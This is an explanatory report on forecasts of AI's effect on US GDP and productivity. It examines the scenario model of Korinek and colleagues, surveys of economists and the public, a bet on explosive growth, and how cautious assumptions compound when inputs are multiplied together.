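When software processes an insurance claim for $19 that cost $20 with a clerk, TFP counts only the $1 saved. But if the clerk moves to another job and produces $20 of something else, GDP rises by about $20, because the economy has that output as well as the processed claim. The difference is the $19 cost of the software, which is subtracted in TFP but not in GDP.

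Korinek and colleagues give a first-order formula for output per worker that separates the effects. In the substantial scenario it works out as follows, in log points:

| Effect | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|
| Cost savings, once capital has grown in proportion | +5.4 |
| Tasks that move from people to machines, minus new human tasks | +6.8 |
| Spending shifts away from the tasks that machines made cheaper | −2.0 |
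| Capital becomes more expensive | −1.5 |
| Total | +8.6 |

The largest contribution depends on how many tasks shift from people to machines and on whether the economy can build enough machines to do them, not on how much AI saves on each task.

The paper assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. This is half of a long-run estimate by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, but Korinek and colleagues say it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

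The assumption requires a lot of investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth roughly $66 trillion, or about half of everything the country would produce between mid-2026 and 2030. The substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion, or a seventh of output over the same period. The model does not track saving, so it does not show where the money would come from. Foreigners could supply some of it, and households would have to consume less to supply the rest.

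Capital supply is one of only two inputs for which the paper reports robustness checks.

| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the paper's choice) | 8.3% | 32.4% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
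| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Scarce capital lowers the GDP gain by a quarter to a third and turns the wage gain into a loss. If capital cannot grow at all, the equations give a GDP gain of only 2.4 percent in the substantial scenario, even before counting the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs.

Korinek and colleagues also describe a mixed case. It combines the substantial scenario's exposure, adoption and gain per task with the extreme scenario's automation and job-search difficulties, and assumes that capital responds by only 1 percent. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

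### Changing one input at a time

The paper changes all the main inputs together, so its results do not show which one matters most. The table below starts from the substantial scenario and moves one input at a time to its modest and then its extreme value. It uses the paper's exact formula for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs immediately. That formula gives a GDP gain of 8.9 percent for the substantial scenario, instead of 8.3.

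| Input changed | Modest and extreme values | GDP gain | First-order TFP gain (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20%, 50% | 5.8% to 15.5% | 2.2 to 5.4 |
| Adoption share | 20%, 60% | 4.3% to 13.8% | 1.6 to 4.9 |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5, 0 | 6.9% to 10.9% | 3.2, unchanged |
| Gain per task (log) | 0.30, 0.80 | 7.8% to 11.1% | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker | 50%, 90% | 7.4% to 9.8% | 3.2, unchanged |

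Exposure and adoption matter most for GDP. The model uses only their product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Raising both to their extreme values gives a GDP gain of about 25 percent, which is halfway (in logarithms) between the substantial and extreme results.

Workplace trials try to measure the gain per task, which matters as much as exposure and adoption for TFP but far less for GDP. If AI cut the cost of each task by only a tenth, GDP in the substantial scenario would still rise by 6.3 percent, while TFP would rise by 0.7 percent and the average wage would fall by about 2 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where machines replace people without being much better at the work. A forecast that reported only GDP would miss both the small TFP gain and the fall in wages.

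The model takes the adoption share as given, whatever the gain per task. In reality, firms would be slower to adopt a tool that cut the cost of a task by a tenth than one that cut it by half, so a low gain would also lower adoption and reduce GDP by more than the table shows.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly affects the results. The paper sets it at 0.5 and does not report results for other values, but any value from 0.3 to 0.9 gives a GDP gain between 8.7 and 9.4 percent in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the gain only from 43 to 42 percent. Bottlenecks limit growth when AI does unlimited work for free, and even the extreme scenario is far from that, with AI doing 30 percent of tasks at a little under half the old cost.

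### Workers between jobs

The same formula gives a gain of 43 percent for the extreme scenario, compared with 32 percent in the full model. Nearly all of the gap comes from the labour market. Employers cut cognitive jobs faster than other occupations can hire, and displaced workers cannot change occupations quickly. In the extreme scenario, a displaced worker's search outside cognitive work is 4 percent as effective as a search within it, compared with 17 percent in normal times. Unemployment reaches 17.9 percent among cognitive workers and 11.9 percent overall. In the modest scenario, the formula and the full model give matching results because very few workers have to change occupations.

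The paper's other robustness check varies how fast pay for cognitive work adjusts. By default, the paper assumes that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Pay adjusts at once | Half the gap closes in a year | Half the gap closes in seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP gain | 36.6% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
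| Cognitive unemployment | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |

The choice changes the GDP gain by about seven points. It matters much more for cognitive workers, who either keep their jobs at little more than half pay or keep their pay and risk losing their jobs. Economists have not agreed on a value for this input, as the paper acknowledges. Workers who stay with an employer rarely take pay cuts, while those who lose a job and change occupation often accept 10 to 20 percent less.

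### Conservative inputs and omissions

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affected 14 percent of labour tasks in mid-2026, an input they call conservative. They base it on the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly. Tasks where AI only assists count half, tasks with little use count zero, and the data date from late 2025.

This cautious assumption does not lower the 2030 results, because the team sets exposure in 2030 separately. It slightly speeds up growth just before 2030, since exposure has to rise further in the same three and a half years.

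Whether an assumption about capital is conservative depends on the outcome being projected. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo study inequality, and they call their capital response conservative because much of the evidence points to a smaller one. A larger response keeps down the return that owners of capital earn, so it understates the rise in inequality, but it also makes the projected GDP gain from AI larger. Halving their figure makes the GDP projection more cautious, but the assumption about investment is still generous.

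Other choices are cautious in effect. The starting gain per task, between 0.30 and 0.45, is about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude. That discount is reasonable, because an estimate based on conversations can easily miss the time people spend checking and correcting the output. The modest scenario keeps the gain at 0.30 through 2030, so it assumes that AI gets no better at the tasks it does. Only the extreme scenario raises the gain much of the way to 1.6.

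The paper leaves out several things that could make the gains larger:

- **Robots.** AI affects only cognitive tasks. This is the main reason the projections stop in 2030.
- **Stronger research feedback.** AI makes the economy richer, which pays for more research, but new ideas do not help AI automate more tasks. The authors say their small research effect is probably a lower bound.
- **Better machines for work that machines already did before 2024.** Acemoglu leaves out the same channel.

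Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers set the inputs themselves, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. That improvement is an input to the model, included in the gain per task, so the scenario shows how such AI would affect the economy, not how likely it is to arrive.

The model leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending enough to cause more layoffs, which would lower GDP. This omission matters little in the modest scenario but a lot in the extreme one, where almost 12 percent of the workforce is unemployed and nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. The model also assumes that displaced workers immediately earn the full wage of their new occupation, which probably overstates the GDP gain.

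Economists who read a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. According to Anthropic, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress by more than the model allows. The reviewers included Acemoglu and Restrepo, and Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

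### What the public's answers imply

The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The team converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them, rather than asking people to predict GDP.

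| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 44% | 20–59% | Between substantial and extreme |
| Adoption share | 40% | 22–61% | Substantial |
| Gain per task (log) | 0.44 | 0.09–1.02 | Substantial |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker | 47% | 25–65% | Modest |

The median GDP gain across respondents is 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and half of the gains fall between 3 and 19 percent. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The others were asked about 2027 or dropped for answering "not sure".

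Anthropic's web page gives the GDP gain from the typical respondent's answers as 10 percent, while the paper gives 8.6 percent. The figures probably differ because they describe different calculations. The paper's figure is the median of the results for each person, and few people give the median answer to every question. Putting the four median answers into the paper's formula gives a gain of about 11 percent before any job-search delays.

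The public's apparent agreement with the substantial scenario is weak support for it. Some respondents seem to have been guessing, since 12 percent said AI could already make a Nobel-level discovery. The survey also did not ask about new tasks or the supply of capital, so the team used the substantial scenario's values for those.

The exposure figure is the most fragile. The team counted how many of the eight tasks a person expected AI to master and treated that as a share of all cognitive work. The typical respondent expected six of the eight, which comes to 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers in the survey were asked how much of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they could, their median answer was 27 percent. Using that answer and keeping the other medians lowers the implied GDP gain from about 11 percent to about 4 percent.

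## What do economists forecast, and does the evidence so far bear them out?

In Korinek and colleagues' model, the public's answers about AI imply that US GDP will be 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. People give much lower figures when asked directly for a growth rate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast from a sample of the public was 2.4 percent growth a year from 2025 to 2029, which matches the average for 2021 to 2025. The economists in the same study forecast 2.5 percent.

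### Who answered, and what they expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the survey with academic economists from October 2025 to February 2026. It asked separately how capable AI will be by 2030 and how the economy would perform at each level of capability.

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3 percent, finished the survey. After the researchers removed people who did not meet their criteria, 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy specialists remained. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with top records in forecasting contests. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and continent changed little, but it can't correct for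 an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on a survey. The extra prizes went to the best written reasons rather than the most accurate forecasts.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow.** AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
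- **Moderate.** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median growth forecasts, first without assuming any particular scenario and then assuming rapid progress.

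| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | Same, if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49 | Same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts forecast nothing close to explosive growth in the rapid scenario. But all groups were less sure about growth in that scenario. The median economist put a 10 percent chance on growth of 7 percent or more in the late 2040s, and a 10 percent chance on 1 percent or less.

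Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. According to the institute's summary of the study, respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles. A few thought that GDP might stop being a useful measure.

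### Can capable AI and modest growth go together?

The economists' answers are at least arithmetically consistent. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. The average of these, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, is 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast.

That check also shows that the 61 percent probability has little effect on the overall forecast. Most of it is for the moderate scenario, in which economists expect growth only 0.6 points faster than in the slow one. If they expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the weighted average would rise to 6.2 percent, even with that scenario's probability still at 14 percent. The overall forecast is therefore modest because economists expect capable AI to raise growth only modestly.

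Timing explains some of it, since the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and the first growth forecast covers the five years to 2029. Adoption explains more, since economists expect people to use generative AI in 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. If AI saves 30 percent of the labour in those extra hours, and labour is 60 percent of costs, TFP rises by about 1.2 percent over six years, or 0.2 points a year. Economists forecast TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, about 0.2 points above the recent rate.

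The forecast of hours is the weak point. A logistic curve through 3.35 and 10.1 percent has a slope of 0.2 a year, half the slope found in surveys that count workers who use generative AI. At the faster slope, the share of hours would reach 30 percent in 2030, above the 24 percent that economists expect even if progress is rapid. But the number of users can grow faster than the time they spend using AI, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for only about 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

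The forecasts for 2050 are harder to defend. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most work by 2030, yet economists expect GDP in 2050 to be only 25 percent larger than in their overall forecast. With an elasticity of 0.3 and displaced workers moving to other tasks, the bottleneck formula gives a 25 percent gain if AI makes just a seventh of the economy's work free. These forecasts would be right if firms took decades to adopt machines that were already cheap and reliable.

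Some respondents probably did not accept the scenario as written. Judging by their written reasons, those who departed from it mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

### What do the forecasters disagree about?

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, rather than about economics. Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors conclude that this is wrong, based on a breakdown of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for 79 percent of the variance. Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario accounts for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario will happen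 accounts for only 0.3 percent.

Their result holds for the people they surveyed, but it follows almost automatically from those people's forecasts. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Because they expect rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, this 13-point gap in probability changes the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. For someone who expects 30 percent growth from rapid progress, the same gap would change it by almost 4 points. The researchers acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs in the industry, which are the beliefs Cunningham was trying to explain.

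People who start with different views of history may also read the same evidence differently. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

### How well have experts forecast AI's progress?

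Forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI system would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They predicted about 13 percent, and the best system scored 50 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in a larger tournament in 2022. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and specialists put it at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. These forecasts are about tests with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest, so experts may underestimate its progress in ordinary work by less.

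Opinion has since shifted towards expecting faster progress. A separate panel that the institute surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists' study did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

If the economists had badly underestimated AI, and the right probabilities were 20 percent for slow progress, 40 for moderate and 40 for rapid, their overall growth forecast would rise only from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. A record of underestimating AI is a reason to doubt the 14 percent probability they give rapid progress, but little reason to doubt the 3.3 percent growth they expect from it. Nobody can test that growth estimate yet, because nothing like the rapid scenario has happened.

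### A baseline of 4 to 5 percent, and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent "a much more reasonable baseline", though they stress that they are not making a forecast. Their baseline is still higher than the growth that the median economist in the survey expects if AI progress is rapid.

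They recommend choosing a level of income first and working out the growth rate from it. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 percent. Since growth would speed up gradually, it would have to exceed the average in the later years. If growth rose evenly from 2 percent, it would have to reach about 7.5 percent in the fifteenth year for the economy to double.

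Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on human services or goods that depend on scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

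Not all five conditions are necessary for a few years of very fast growth, although requiring them all makes the outcome look improbable. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in a year even though AI affects no physical work and has only a small effect on research. The scenario does depend on the third condition, because it needs very heavy investment. The list is a stronger argument against a decade of double-digit growth, because spending would have time to shift to whatever remains scarce.

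Moll has also bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed to on the social network X in mid-August. The side expecting fast growth wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. This definition means that a rebound from a recession does not count.

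| Expects fast growth | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The four-to-one odds imply a 20 percent chance of fast growth. The bet uses official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, adjusts the payments for inflation, and counts only humans in the population. If the increase is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. If MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

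The bet's 15 percent threshold is very high. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth per person would be almost exactly 15 percent after subtracting population growth, so even that scenario might not meet it. If US income per person grew by 10 percent a year until the end of 2033, it would nearly double and Moll would still win. The bet therefore tests whether growth becomes explosive by 2033 and would not distinguish Moll's baseline from the survey's 2.5 percent.

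### Growth so far

The US economy has grown at about the rate economists forecast. IP Carrier's blog post *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026), relaying a report from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, puts growth at around 2.5 percent a year over the past three years, while job growth slowed to almost zero. Output per worker has therefore recently grown close to 2.5 percent a year, compared with the long-run average of about 2 percent. Forecasters expect GDP to grow by 2.6 percent in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*.

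AI is probably not the main cause of the recent pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. The timing is good evidence that generative AI did not start the pickup, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then. The researchers still expect large and lasting productivity gains from AI, and possibly faster growth within several years.

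AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Spending on data centres has surged, and demand for parts such as memory chips has raised prices enough to increase overall inflation, as Carollo and colleagues report. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites an estimate that five large technology companies made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025, about 1.5 percent of US GDP.

Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If AI spending went up by $300 billion in one year and half of the increase went to imported equipment, US production would rise by $150 billion, adding about 0.5 percentage points to growth. If spending stayed at the new level, it would add nothing to growth the following year, even though firms were building just as many data centres. TFP would not rise in either year unless the finished data centres made the economy more efficient.

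National accounts also miss some AI investment. They count a data centre as output as soon as it is built, but companies often record the cost of training models, refining data and creating applications as running expenses. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) concludes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating the wider productivity gains.

Evidence from firms is similarly mixed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured productivity gains from AI are smaller than the gains executives perceive. Time that employees save does not always become output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people put all the time they save to productive use. If AI halves the time a task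 takes and the employee finishes early, the firm produces no more.

The executives attribute most of their gains to innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, so the standard formula would leave out many of those gains.

### Forecasts for 2027

Wall Street does not expect AI to speed up growth in 2027. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and other firms forecast US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent that year, slower than in 2026, according to The Business Times' summary of their end-of-year outlooks. This is mainly because they expect AI investment to grow less quickly and the boost from tax cuts to fade. Goldman Sachs' chief US economist does not expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.

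Bank of America's economists warn that another year of double-digit investment growth could raise demand, wages and inflation, while a collapse in AI spending would hurt share prices, consumption and jobs. JPMorgan's economists expect only a mild slowdown, but liken the economy to an aircraft flying on one engine.

Elon Musk guessed in September that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from 2 to 4 percent, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. He and the banks disagree mainly about the next twelve months. Much of the wider dispute about AI and growth concerns the years after 2027, which the banks' outlooks provide little evidence about.

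### Why the data cannot yet separate small effects from large ones

The small and large projections barely differ for the years before 2027. All three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026. Multiplying their starting inputs gives a total rise in TFP of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent by then, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch. Growth over the last three years is therefore consistent with all three scenarios, though another three years at 2.5 percent would be surprising under the extreme one.

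The scenarios differ little at first. If AI raises TFP by 2.9 percent once people use it on all exposed work, as Acemoglu's inputs imply, the fastest adoption curve adds about 0.26 percentage points to TFP growth in the year to mid-2027 and the slowest adds 0.07. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a difference of 0.2 points, though larger gains per task would widen the gap.

US productivity growth typically varies by about one percentage point from year to year. The table shows how many years of data an economist would need to detect an extra contribution from AI. A contribution counts as detected if it is at least twice the standard error of average growth. The table assumes that each year's growth is independent and that the economist knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

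| AI's addition to yearly growth (points) | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 (Acemoglu) | about 800 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | less than 1 |

Within a year or two, national data can therefore refute a forecast of very fast growth, but they can't confirm Acemoglu's estimate soon enough to be useful. The true waiting times are longer still, because economists don't know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Unmeasured spending on reorganisation can lower measured growth at first, and the investment boom can raise it. Slower immigration and hiring can also change output per worker, if firms mainly cut back on hiring inexperienced people.

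A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore recommends watching whether growth led by AI investment turns into productivity gains and changes in the labour market. According to the note, signs of this are limited so far, although financial markets react strongly to news about AI. In February, Daly (2026), then president of the San Francisco Fed, likewise called the effect on productivity uncertain in *The AI Moment?* and said policymakers need to look for early indicators in business as well as in the data.

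Musk's forecast of 4 percent growth is one of the few AI growth forecasts that a single year of national data could contradict. Growth near 4 percent would not prove him right about the cause, because a second surge in data-centre construction could produce some of it without making the rest of the economy more productive.

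## Are conservative assumptions a virtue or a systematic bias?

National statistics will take years to distinguish a small AI effect from a moderate one, so forecasters have to rely partly on judgement. Many academic economists choose values that imply a smaller effect, and they can usually defend each one. Problems arise when a forecaster multiplies several such values together, or when someone uses the result for a purpose its author did not intend.

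### The case for caution

Acemoglu takes his inputs from published studies and official data, so a reader who doubts an input can look it up and change it. Nobody has observed the parameters that matter most in models of explosive growth, such as the computing power that full automation would require. Acemoglu (2024) argued in Project Syndicate that neither economic theory nor the data support the exuberant forecasts of technology leaders.

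The US economy grew steadily through electrification, the car and the internet, which is also a reason for caution. Anyone who had expected one of them to raise growth permanently to 5 percent would have been wrong. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated over longer spans. It is much faster today than before the Industrial Revolution, and farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers.

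He also noted that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those countries could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, which the richest economies can't do. But their record suggests that building factories and moving people into new jobs need not keep growth below 10 percent.

Recent US productivity data could easily lead a forecaster to raise an estimate for the wrong reason. Labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the labour market explains this better than AI does. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and hours have since grown more slowly while output has grown at its earlier pace. Hours slowed most in the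 industries that had kept the most surplus workers, and none of six measures of AI exposure predicts where hours slowed most.

The industry productivity figures end in 2024, so this test misses much of the period in which firms adopted AI, but it is still good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup.

A further argument for caution is that growth models produce explosive growth too easily. Moll and Imas point out that even a textbook model with seemingly innocuous settings produces it. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how robust the same result was in GATE. If a model produces explosive growth under most reasonable settings, that result is weak evidence about the real economy.

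With Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings, the standard formula gives growth far below explosive rates even if firms use AI profitably on every task, so a low result isn't evidence against explosive growth.

### Who gains from a large number?

Several of the highest forecasts come from people who build AI or have worked for companies that do. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

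Moll and Imas's main explanation is that people extrapolate from their surroundings to the whole economy. A programmer whose job has changed completely in a year knows a lot about one of the occupations AI has affected most, but has no special knowledge of hospitals or building sites. They also suggest motivated reasoning and the appeal of growth theory's elegant mathematics.

AI companies have a financial motive to forecast high growth, since they raise funds on the promise of large markets. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, by an investment strategist, partly attributes AI experts' higher growth forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey to "talking your own book", or promoting one's own financial interests. The survey only weakly supports this explanation. AI experts and economists gave the same median forecast for 2025–2029, and nearly half of the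 AI experts worked on policy rather than for AI companies. Better knowledge of AI could also explain why the AI experts expected more growth from rapid progress.

People outside AI companies also want large numbers. Acemoglu wrote in Fortune that analysts, consultants and business leaders are desperate for anything that will raise productivity growth. Sceptics have interests too. Moll, for example, will lose $40,000 if growth is fast enough. A forecaster's interest is a good reason to check the inputs, but it does not show which of them are wrong. Readers can easily check the inputs to Anthropic's scenarios because the paper includes every equation, but they cannot check the inputs behind a remark in an interview.

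### The case that caution misleads

Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, accuses technologists of too much optimism and mainstream economists of "tunnel vision". The charge against economists is most concrete when a forecaster measures inputs once and then holds them fixed for a decade. Even slow improvement adds up when the formula multiplies those inputs. If the exposed share of work, the profitable share and the cost saving each rose by 5 percent a year, each would grow by less than two-thirds over ten years, but their product would be 4.3 times as large. That would raise Acemoglu's 0.66 percent to 2.9 percent.

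Forecasters have often been too quick to expect a trend to flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives examples from energy forecasters, who repeatedly expected new solar installations to level off, and the United Nations, which repeatedly expected the decline in birth rates to slow. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school predicted that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do would soon flatten, but the next model exceeded their forecast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author had assumed that AI companies' growth would slow as it does at other software firms, before Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter.

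These examples include only cases where caution failed, so they can't show how often it fails. The same blog post notes that the airspeed record did flatten, and productivity forecasters have mostly predicted too much growth. British official forecasts made after the 2008 financial crisis predicted a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. A company's revenue is also a poor guide to GDP, because customers may pay for AI with money they would have spent on something else.

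The low projections also leave out channels such as new products and faster research, which would mostly add to growth. They leave out some losses too, such as damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks and from the extra warming that higher output and energy use would cause. Over ten years the omitted benefits are probably larger than the omitted losses, but nobody has tested this judgement.

Readers often drop the qualifications that make a cautious estimate defensible. AI Frontiers writes that Acemoglu "projects" a gain of 0.71 percent, but his draft gave that figure as an upper limit. An upper limit calculated from a few channels then appears in a chart beside central forecasts that cover many more.

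### How four cautious inputs compound

Suppose a forecaster multiplies four inputs and is equally unsure about each. Each input follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The inputs are independent, so an error in one gives no information about the others. To be careful, she sets each input at its 20th percentile, which the true value has a one-in-five chance of falling below.

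The 20th percentile of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so her total is 4 × 0.84, or 3.37, of these standard deviations below its middle. The sum of four independent inputs has a standard deviation only twice that of one input, because some errors cancel out. Her total is therefore 3.37/2, or 1.68, of its own standard deviations below the middle, near the 5th percentile.

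The table shows how far the total moves if each input's 80th percentile is 1.5 times its median.

| Setting for all four inputs | Total, compared with its median | Chance that the true total is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0.20 | 5% |
| 34th percentile | 0.44 | 20% |
| Median | 1.0 | 50% |
| 66th percentile | 2.25 | 80% |
| 80th percentile | 5.1 | 95% |

A forecaster who wants a total with a one-in-five chance of being too high should therefore set each input only slightly low, at its 34th percentile. By the same arithmetic, an optimist who sets four inputs at their 80th percentiles gets a total with only a 5 percent chance of being too low.

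The total's percentile depends on how the inputs are correlated. Cheaper and more reliable AI would raise exposure, the profitable share and the cost saving together. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, four inputs at the 20th percentile put the total at the 14th percentile, compared with the 5th if the inputs are independent. With perfect correlation, the total would be at the 20th. But some inputs probably move in opposite directions, because a broader definition of exposure includes tasks on which AI saves less. If exposure and the cost saving have a correlation of −0.5 and the other pairs are uncorrelated, the total falls to the 3rd percentile.

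Acemoglu's main conservative choices are his strict cut-off for exposure and his use of computer vision to estimate the profitable share. If two inputs are at their 20th percentiles and two are at their medians, the total is at its 20th percentile, so his calculation may be cautious without being extreme. Calling the result an upper bound is harder to defend, since in this example the true total would have an 80% chance of being higher.

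### The middle, the average and the worst case

A median forecast is the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. An unlikely outcome hardly affects it, however large. Suppose growth has an 86 percent chance of averaging 2.5 percent a year for ten years and a 14 percent chance of averaging 10 percent. The median forecast is 28 percent growth over the decade. The mean, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 46 percent, or 3.9 percent a year. If the chance of fast growth rose from 14 to 40 percent, the median would not change.

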